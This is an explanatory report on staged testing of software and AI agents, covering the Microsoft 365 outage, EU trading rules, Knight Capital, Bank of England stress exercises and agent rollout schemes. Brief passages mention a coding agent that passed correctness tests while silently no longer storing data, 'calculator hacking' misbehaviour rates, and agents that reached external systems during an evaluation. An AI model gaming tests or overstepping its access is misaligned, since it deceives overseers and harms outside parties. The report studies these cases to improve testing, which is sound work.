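Staging every change wouldn't have prevented the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. The faulty software change began rolling out in July and then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing problems (Spiker, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, 2026). On 12 November, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. Many customers couldn't use their e-mail or other services for almost a full day (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026).

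Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect that appeared only under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled all three together.

During a Microsoft Exchange outage, the system automatically sent failed servers' traffic to the others and overloaded them too. Repeated connection attempts by users' devices then complicated the recovery, as CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* describes. This resembles a metastable failure.

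Three months at full deployment provides much stronger evidence than any canary, but for a failure that depends on the day's conditions, it amounts to only about 100 observations. By the 3/n rule, 100 days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3% a day, or roughly one failure a month. This bound also assumes that conditions stay the same, but the Teams traffic had arrived only about 15 hours before the outage.

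Microsoft's laboratory tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, so the weaker machines gave a less strict test.

A different kind of live test might have caught the defect. Because the defect made individual servers unresponsive, engineers could have sent a few production servers more than their normal share of traffic, including traffic from Teams, until each carried the load expected at a peak during maintenance. Only the users connected to those servers would have been at risk. The test would have used real equipment and real traffic at a load the service as a whole had not yet reached.

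## How finance combines test environments, limits and system-wide exercises

A trading firm can't start a market panic to see how its software would react, so it has to simulate one in a test environment, then enter the real market with small orders. EU law requires both steps. Neither step shows what happens when many firms' programs respond to the same event, so the Bank of England has run an exercise in which about 50 firms worked through the same hypothetical crisis.

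### From the test environment to the live market

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) governs firms whose software sets some part of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Suppose a firm has written a program that trades bank shares on three exchanges. The firm has to take these steps:

1. It tests the program in an environment separate from live trading. The program must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must keep working in a stressed market, and staff must be able to switch it off.
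2. It runs a *conformance test* for each exchange, to check that the program reads the exchange's data correctly and works with its matching logic, the rules that pair buyers with sellers.
3. Someone whom senior management has chosen for the job authorises the release.
4. Before the program goes live, the firm limits how many different shares it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and how many exchanges it may use.
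5. Once the program is live, traders and a separate risk team watch it in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once.

The fourth step, *controlled deployment*, also applies to a program that has already worked well on another exchange. It resembles a canary but is less demanding as an experiment, since the regulation doesn't require a control group or a minimum observation window and lets the firm choose the size of the limits. Controlled deployment limits what the program can do, like the $20 cap on the refund agent in the earlier example, whereas a canary by itself mostly limits how many people encounter the program.

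Some limits stay in place after the early stage. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from the normal price, and cap the number of messages they send. They must also have a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on.

Once a year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. After a quiet half-year, this may fall short of the volumes seen in a crisis. For example, a firm whose busiest recent day brought 10 million messages can pass at 20 million, even if the last crisis brought 50 million.

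The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) checked ten trading firms against Britain's version of these rules. It found that firms released programs slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. The quality of their simulations varied more. Some firms quickly added each new market crisis to their test data, while others used unsophisticated tests or too few scenarios. The review covers procedures, so it doesn't show whether the firms with better simulations had fewer failures.

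### Small changes and AI

A firm has to test again after a material change. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, gives examples of changes that might be material in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). They include new decision rules, a new data supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component.

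ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when an adjustment raises the average order size by more than 5%. Twenty adjustments of 4% each would more than double the order size without triggering a new test. A firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested, instead of the one just before it.

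The trading rules don't mention AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA still expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. It notes that some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading software then acts on, often without human involvement. When such firms set their order limits, they should consider the full range of signals the AI might produce. This is sensible, because a limit on order size works even if nobody foresaw the signal that led to the order.

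### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight had been preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that began that day. From 27 July, it installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

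The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and didn't test Power Peg again. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

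The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that marker arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth began sending orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

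While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and now started running there too.

Knight had installed its code in stages, on more machines each day, but it hadn't run a canary. The orders that would use the code came only when the exchange's programme opened, so the earlier days probably didn't test the new function. Similarly, Google's faulty code later passed through every region without running. Knight also didn't compare the servers' output, which would have made the eighth server stand out almost immediately.

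The fault was also in the old version, which operators usually treat as the safe control. The incoming orders had changed, and the old code was no longer safe for them. An agent can have the same problem if its operator rolls it back after other systems have started sending it a new kind of request.

More testing of the new code probably wouldn't have helped, since the code worked. The SEC lists several simpler measures that could have prevented the losses. A second technician could have checked all eight servers. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing count. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

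Checking the servers would have been the simplest fix, but it guards against only one mistake. An automatic limit would have contained the damage whatever the cause. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. If the holdings grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within a second.

To catch this kind of loop, ESMA's briefing expects firms to check the running total of the small orders against the original order, because each small order can look normal. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk traded on leftover test data, and it responded by fixing only that system. It later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

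### Testing against a market that does not react

Knight's failure began in one firm, so that firm's own checks could have caught it. Other failures arise only when many firms' programs interact. A firm can test how its trading program handles a crisis by replaying prices from a past one or inventing a scenario. But recorded prices don't respond to the program's own sales, and they reflect what other firms' programs did years ago rather than what they would do now.

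Suppose a program sells £1 million of a certain bond for every 1% that its price falls, and each £1 million sold lowers the price by another 0.03%. If N firms run similar programs, each 1% fall leads to a further fall of g = 0.03N per cent. Bad news that lowers the price by 3% then leads to a total fall of

3% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 3% / (1 − g),

as long as g is below 1.

| Firms running the program | Fall after two rounds of selling | Final fall |
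|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 8.1% | 30% |
| 34 | 9.2% | No limit until other buyers step in |

A firm that replays recorded prices sees the same 3% fall no matter how many others run the program. The yearly volume test doesn't measure how extra orders would move the price either, because it only checks whether the firm's computers can handle twice as many.

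Controlled deployment can miss the problem too. If all 30 firms start at the same time with sales capped at a tenth of the normal size, g is 0.09 and the bond falls by 3.3%. Each firm sees an uneventful launch and lifts its cap. A regulatory sandbox that examines one firm at a time would also miss the problem.

Real markets are less mechanical, because some investors buy when prices fall and the effect of a sale changes from hour to hour. But no firm can work out g from its own records, because g depends on what the other firms would do.

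### Asking fifty firms at once

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its first *system-wide exploratory scenario*, in which it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would act under stress. The Bank of England (2024) calls it the first exercise of its kind in the world. Central banks had previously studied the whole system with models, which capture complex behaviour poorly, or tested real firms one sector at a time, which leaves out how sectors affect one another.

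All the firms received the same scenario, in which geopolitical tensions cause a sudden two-week market shock. Interest rates on British government bonds rise by 1.15 percentage points, company bonds lose value too, and a hedge fund collapses.

In the first round, investors and insurers worked out their losses day by day and explained what they would do and why. Banks stated how much they would lend and which bonds they would buy. The Bank compared the answers, combined them, and added estimates for firms that weren't taking part.

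It then told the firms where their plans clashed. For the second round, it also made the scenario worse to reflect how the firms' own actions would have affected the market. Company bonds lost more value, borrowing became harder, and the firms reconsidered their plans.

The most useful finding was about *repo*, a short-term loan secured on bonds. Many investors expected to borrow more this way in a crisis. Banks would renew almost all their existing repo loans, but would lend more to fewer than a fifth of the participating clients. They had the money, but worried that clients might default. Each bank's caution and each investor's plan were reasonable on their own, but the investors' plans couldn't all work. Testing a single firm could not have revealed this.

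In this scenario the mismatch did little damage, because most investors had other sources of cash. The market for company bonds in sterling did worse:

- Funds that help pension schemes manage interest-rate risk ask the schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their reserves.
- To raise part of it, the schemes withdraw money from company bond funds.
- Those funds have to sell about £7 billion of assets, roughly half of them probably in sterling markets.
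- Banks are willing to hold only about £4 billion of the better-rated sterling bonds in total, and five banks account for 85% of that.

Other firms want to sell at the same time, and buyers looking for low prices are slow to arrive. The Bank concluded that this market could suddenly run out of buyers, and that prices would have to fall fast before anyone bought. When conditions worsened in the second round, most banks cut their planned purchases by at least 20%. Others kept theirs the same or raised them, so the total fell only slightly, but the three largest buyers accounted for an even larger share of it.

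The government bond market coped with the sales, which used up about 70% of what banks were prepared to hold before demanding a better price. If the markets that banks use to protect themselves against losses had deteriorated severely, the figure would have been 130%. A simple pass-or-fail result would not have shown that this one plausible change would have turned the pass into a fail.

### How far the answers can be trusted

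The firms taking part accounted for over 60% of trading in government bonds, but the sample leaned towards large firms. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and the Bank notes that bank managers might be more cautious about buying in a real crisis than they said they would be.

Two rounds may not be enough either. In the bond example, two rounds of selling reveal almost the whole fall when ten firms run the program, but barely a quarter of it when 30 do. An exercise with few rounds can show that firms make a shock worse, but may badly understate how much worse when the effect is strong. A tester who saw that the second fall was 90% of the first could extrapolate, provided that firms keep reacting in the same way.

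The results also go out of date. The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds as a group were lending cash through repo on government bonds. By the time the report came out thirteen months later, they were large borrowers. The Bank warns against treating the figures as a forecast and considers the findings about behaviour more lasting. That seems right, because banks will probably remain reluctant to lend to clients that might fail, even as positions change.

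Operators of AI agents could use the same method. The wholesaler in the earlier example could ask every shop what its purchasing agent does when the price service goes down. If most shops answer that it switches to the same rival wholesaler, that rival is likely to fail next. The wholesaler could learn this from a questionnaire, without running a simulation. Operators could also go further than the Bank by running the agents to see what they do, instead of relying on what staff expect.

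### Private markets and AI

The Bank is now repeating the exercise for *private markets*, where companies raise money from investment funds and other lenders without using a public exchange. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* notes that these markets have grown greatly in Britain over two decades and have never been through a severe recession at their present size.

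This exercise began in December 2025 and again has two rounds, so that the Bank can account for firms' effects on one another (Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025)). Forty-six firms agreed to take part (The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026)). In June 2026 they received the scenario, a five-year global recession. In it, share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4% (the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026)). The final report is due in early 2027.

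The longer scenario could expose slower failures than the first exercise could, such as lenders gradually withdrawing from one type of company. But firms can predict their actions in the fourth year of a recession less confidently than their actions in the next few days.

In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the sector. This test would be harder to run by questionnaire. A pension scheme can look up its own policy on which assets to sell first, but a firm may not know what its trading agent would do in conditions the agent has never faced. If several firms used the same underlying model, their agents might also all do the same thing even though their staff had described different plans.

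### Trading halts

Exchanges also have *circuit breakers*, which automatically stop trading when prices move too far. They work even when nobody predicted the failure. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply near the end of the trading day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days.

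In the bond example with 30 firms, a halt at 7% would come during the second round of selling, long before the price had fallen by 30%. The pause gives buyers time to arrive and staff time to find out what their programs are doing. If the same programs resume with the same rules, the selling resumes too, so halts work best together with the EU's requirement that firms be able to cancel all their orders. The real-time alerts that the regulation requires also cover programs that set off an exchange's circuit breaker.

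Trading halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended it. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The two limits were also close together, so after a 5% fall had paused trading, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market.

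A halt also responds only to what it measures. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but it was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so a limit on the whole index would probably not have stopped it. Stopping it required limits on single stocks or on Knight itself.

A shared service for agents can have a similar cut-off, such as the queue limit in AWS's example, but reopening it is difficult. Exchanges commonly restart with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and sets one price for them. A price service has no such auction, so the waiting agents would have to return at staggered times, as Google plans for its restarting programs.

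## What each method costs and in what order to use them

Each method misses some types of failure, so an operator usually needs several. Weighing them against each other is hard because a simulation mainly costs money, while a live test also puts people at risk.

### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | Simulation | Shadow running | Canary and ramp | Pilot or regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and engineering | High for large populations | A second answer to every copied request | Low once a release system exists | Mostly staff time |
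| Delay | Hours to weeks | Days | Days to weeks | Months |
| Harm to exposed people | None | None directly | Small at first, then possibly large | Limited by agreed caps |
| Harm to people outside the test | None if the isolation holds | Extra load on shared services | Any spillover | Any spillover |
| Reversibility | Complete | Almost complete | Partial: payments and messages remain | Partial: people's habits change too |
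| Main source of false confidence | The models leave out the cause | Nobody reacts to the outputs | The share is small, or no trigger occurs | Extra supervision hides failures |

Testing one agent at a time is cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, uses about 1,000 runs per agent. Those runs cost an estimated $50 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $500 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

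Simulating a population costs more because every agent acts at every step. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes 312 simulations of small agent communities, typically with about 16 agents and 46 steps. The simulations used 1.3 billion tokens in total, the fragments of text that suppliers charge for. At GPT-4o's prices, that comes to about $3,700, or $12 a run. At the same cost per agent, a run of the same length with all 10,000 purchasing agents from the wholesaler example would cost about $7,500. It takes 59 runs without a failure to get the upper bound on the failure rate below 5%, and those would cost about $440,000.

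This estimate assumes that costs grow in proportion to the number of agents. They roughly did in *AgentEconomist* (2026), a system that designs and runs economic simulations. Its example with only five households takes about 20 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 households would take four weeks, unless engineers ran more of the work in parallel. If each agent also has to read messages from all the others, costs grow faster than the number of agents.

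Simulation can also save time, as Nubank's shorter development times suggest. An operator can't speed up a live stage in the same way, because complaints and outages take time to appear. This delay causes harm when the new version fixes a dangerous flaw in the old one.

Even tests before release can harm outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents this for agents that reached external systems during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

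A live test is hardest to reverse when it involves other companies. Reid and colleagues point out that if an agent agrees to an unauthorised deal, the other side may already have shipped the goods or committed its own subcontractors. The transition can be dangerous too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, warns that a change may be correct once complete but unsafe while engineers are applying it. A ramp prolongs this in-between state, since old and new agents have to work together for days.

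The harm from false confidence appears only after full release, so it is easy to overlook when budgeting for a test. In the wholesaler's example, a four-day ramp gave no warning 94% of the time. An operator who relaxed its monitoring after such a ramp would be worse off than if it had not run the ramp at all. Reid and colleagues advise testers to ask in advance what would happen if a test missed a critical failure and the operator used the result to justify deployment.

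### Counting user-days

One simple measure of live exposure is the *user-day*, meaning one person using the new version for one day. With N users, and stages with exposure shares p₁, p₂, … that last T₁, T₂, … days, the total is

N × (p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + …).

Suppose a service with a million users gives a new agent to 1% of them for a day, 10% for a day and 50% for two days. Before full release, the exposure is

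1,000,000 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 2) = 1,110,000 user-days.

That exposure equals slightly more than one day of full release, and 90% of it comes from the last stage. If the agent harms one user in 10,000 each day, the operator can expect one victim on the first day, ten on the second and 100 over the last two days. Extending an early stage therefore adds little exposure. Running the 1% stage for ten days instead of one would add only 8% to the total and allow more time for a trigger to occur.

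The sum understates the harm if the new agent also affects people who still use the old one. Let h be the average daily harm to a person with the new version, and s the average daily harm to a person without it. Over the four days, the total harm is

1,110,000 h + 2,890,000 s.

On the first day, 99 people use the old version for every person using the new one. If spillover harms each of those 99 people 1/99 as much as the new version harms its own user, the total harm doubles. If a shared service collapses for everyone, the harm to each person on the old version (s) is about as large as the harm to each person on the new one (h), so a 10% stage does about ten times the harm calculated from the new version's users alone.

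The sum also leaves out people who aren't users, such as the San Franciscans who needed the ambulance and fire engines that Waymo's cars delayed. Some harm also outlasts the exposure. A false note in an agent's memory may take one user-day to create and cause trouble for months. If the operator withdraws ten versions in a row, each at the end of its second day, they use 1.1 million user-days without any version reaching the last stage.

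### Which method finds which failure

In the table, the simulation covers the whole population, the canary lasts about a day, the ramp takes a week or two, and the pilot runs for several months. In the sandbox, a regulator supervises firms one at a time. The marks are judgements based on how each method works and on the cases described earlier, because nobody has measured detection rates for all these combinations.

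| Failure | Simulation | Shadow running | Canary | Ramp | Pilot | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring fault | Likely: many cheap runs | Likely: many real inputs | Likely: direct comparison with a control | Likely: catches rarer faults | Likely: staff review cases | Likely: agreed measures and close review |
| Threshold failure | Likely: full adoption, if the shared service is modelled | Unlikely: outputs have no effect | Unlikely: share too small | Possible: if the share crosses the threshold and a trigger occurs | Possible: if everyone in a closed group switches | Unlikely: limits keep volumes low |
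| Synchronised failure | Possible: if the tester thinks of the trigger | Possible: many drafts to compare on the same day | Unlikely: trigger rarely comes in time | Possible: more days for a trigger | Possible: months for a trigger | Possible: regulator can spot shared suppliers |
| Slow failure | Possible: agents can drift, but modelled people may not adapt | Unlikely: nobody uses the outputs | Unlikely: too short | Unlikely: usually too short | Possible: months of use, but extra supervision | Possible: same strengths and limits as a pilot |
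| Failure between operators | Possible: with stand-ins for other firms' agents | Unlikely: other agents never reply | Unlikely: one firm's data | Unlikely: one firm's data | Possible: if other firms join | Possible: regulator sees several firms |

No single method is likely to catch a synchronised failure, a slow failure or a failure between operators. Adding a second method doesn't always help. A canary and a short ramp both miss slow failures because they end too soon, so passing both is hardly better evidence against slow failures than passing one.

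Shadow running can reveal some synchronised failures. When it covers all of an operator's traffic, the operator can use the logs to check, for example, whether thousands of shopping agents would have chosen the same insurer at once after a price cut, but not how the insurer would have responded.

### A combined procedure

An operator can use simulation to decide where live tests should look, and live tests to check the simulation. With the 10,000 purchasing agents, the procedure would go as follows:

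1. Simulate the whole population at full adoption, then at the shares in between. The simulation puts the retry threshold somewhere between 5% and 12.5%, depending on how often the agents retry. The operator limits retries to one for every five requests, and now has to find out whether the limit works.
2. Before each live stage, write down a forecast, a margin of error, and the result that would stop the release. Name the person who can stop it.
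3. Set live stages on either side of the suspected threshold, for example at 4% and 15%.
4. Before going above the threshold anywhere else, saturate a closed segment, meaning that every agent in it gets the new version. This could be one city with its own copy of the price service.
5. Supply the trigger under supervision. Engineers cut off the price service for one minute, first during the 4% stage and then in the closed segment.
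6. Compare the outcome with the forecast.
7. If they disagree, stop and find out why, even if the outcome is better than the forecast.

The outage at 4% lets the operator check whether the retry limit works without risking a lasting collapse. The service should recover either way, in about 4 minutes if the limit works and about 9 if it doesn't. In the saturated city, the service should recover in about 24 minutes if the limit works and not at all if it doesn't, but a collapse there would not spread to the rest of the country.

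The margin of error should reflect how accurate such forecasts usually are. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rate. An operator who stopped at every gap larger than a factor of two would often stop for little reason, while a limit of ten would still have caught the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The margin can be much tighter for recovery times in a well-understood queue.

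After a stop, the operator has to decide what to repair. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the agent broke a written requirement under conditions that the tests were meant to cover, engineers should fix the agent and add a test. If it met every requirement but people reject what it did, the requirements need to change. If real conditions differed from the modelled ones, the model needs to change, and perhaps the agent too. In each case, the new version has to go through the tests again.

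### How good the evidence is for each step

Writing down forecasts has the best support, because OpenAI's frozen forecasts left nobody able to explain away the calculator-hacking error afterwards.

Most of the evidence that simulation can find thresholds comes from ordinary software. In AWS's example, a simulator predicted a collapse that an emulator then confirmed. Reid and colleagues recommend adding agents to a simulation until its behaviour changes abruptly, but they don't compare a simulated tipping point with a real one. Such a comparison for language-model agents would be valuable.

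The case for placing live stages around a threshold rests on arithmetic and on evidence from markets, such as German petrol stations, where effects changed with the share of adopters. No trial has compared these stages with an ordinary ramp. Margins at the petrol stations rose under full local adoption, which also supports saturating a closed segment, though less firmly than an experiment would.

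Supplying triggers is established practice at companies such as Netflix. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends it for agents because real incidents are rare, costly and unevenly observed. It also says a test should specify the limits, the signals that reveal a breach, the rollback, and the time allowed for a response. Without those, a tester can't tell whether the agent would have been stopped in time. The load test that brought down part of Twitter shows that these tests need real supervision.

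Stopping on disagreement depends mainly on someone having the authority to stop. Google's staff sometimes shipped broken releases after a failed canary, so a warning alone isn't enough. Lonkar asks for an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit power to act on it. He also recommends recording the versions involved, the amount of exposure, and any steps to compensate for errors. This record lets people check later whether the rule was followed.

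### Published schemes

In 2025, Reid and colleagues proposed four stages: simple simulations, isolated tests under realistic constraints, a pilot with extra oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage is meant to check the assumptions of the one before. This is the published scheme closest to the combined procedure, because it was written for groups of agents.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes seven stages. An operator replays known failures, simulates rare events, tries the agent with imitation tools, attacks it deliberately, runs it in shadow mode, releases a canary, and then keeps monitoring. Adding records from shadow mode to the replay tests makes those tests more realistic.

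They group the stages behind three gates. The first allows no repeat of serious past failures, and the third requires an automatic rollback if the live agent breaks a rule. For the second, they suggest that safety-critical agents should cause a catastrophe in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test runs. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. At the prices in *Risky-Bench*, that would cost $150 to $1,500 for one agent. For the 10,000 purchasing agents, it would cost about $23 million. The gate is practical for single agents, but an operator testing a large population has to search for specific failure mechanisms instead of waiting for failures to appear in ordinary runs.

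In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) recommend that before release an operator record every step the agent takes, set acceptance criteria, run complete tasks in a close copy of the live system, and prepare human oversight and a rollback. They say that failures are "orders of magnitude cheaper" to fix at this point than in production, but give no figures. They also acknowledge that no accepted standard exists for when an agent has been tested enough. In the open-source agent projects they cite, only 7% to 8% of tests cover areas such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those concern security, so tests of how an agent behaves during an outage are probably rare.

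Krentsel and colleagues propose starting with replay and simulation, then moving to shadow running, a canary and a gradual release, with faults deliberately introduced before the last two stages. They say engineers should calibrate each cheap test against the next, more realistic one, so that a version that passes the first will probably pass the second. How to calibrate the tests and how to detect when the calibration is out of date are still open research problems.

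All four schemes move from cheap, artificial tests towards realistic ones. The combined procedure adds a saturated closed segment and live stages around a suspected threshold. Both matter only when agents affect one another. For an agent that works alone and puts little load on shared services, the seven stages are more detailed and probably the better choice.

### Relying mainly on simulation or on live stages

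The best reason to rely mainly on simulation is that a staged rollout can find a threshold only by crossing it, which harms everyone who depends on the shared service, including people who never agreed to a test. A tester can simulate thousands of outages at any share without that harm. The results can be useful even if they misplace the threshold, because a fix such as the retry limit works wherever the threshold lies.

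People who would rely mainly on staged rollout can cite an example from Krentsel and colleagues. A coding agent asked to speed up a simple database made it six times faster. The new version passed every correctness test but no longer stored data. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked. More runs of the same test would also have passed, but the first real customers would have lost their data.

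Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can certify that a model includes everything that matters. People also learn what they want by watching an agent work. A company may first realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds when its agent pays one of more than $1,000. But they acknowledge that live testing is slow and costly. It also covers only the situations that happen to arise.

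When the harm is small and reversible and depends on how people behave, an early canary release is more useful than an elaborate simulation. When a shared service could collapse, the operator should put most of its effort into simulation and design, and use small live stages to measure the simulation's inputs, such as how often agents retry.

### When several operators are involved

A company that controls every agent and shared service can carry out the whole procedure alone. Once other companies' agents take part, no single company can set the exposure share for the population, and each can stop only its own agents.

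If the companies deal with one another on a common platform, the platform can coordinate testing and rollout. Reid and colleagues suggest making joint tests a condition of participation, with a shared test environment and shared results. The platform could also choose the closed segment and suspend agents when forecasts prove wrong. A cooling-off period before transactions become final would give people time to reverse mistakes. Methods for hosting many companies' agents in one test are still under development. Until they are ready, an operator can test against plausible stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, though copies overlook the same things the original does.

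The owner of a shared service can do part of this without a formal agreement. The wholesaler can see the total load, count each shop's retries, announce a short outage drill, and refuse excessive requests. It can't see whether the agents all move to a rival wholesaler when its own service is down. A regulator can ask, as the Bank of England did with its 50 firms, but it usually has power only over the firms it supervises.

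On the open internet, nobody has the authority to bring all the operators together, and an operator may not even know which agents it should simulate. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary and putting hard limits on how fast one's own agents can act and how much they can spend. Operators can share incident reports voluntarily, but the infrastructure to monitor the whole population of agents doesn't exist yet.
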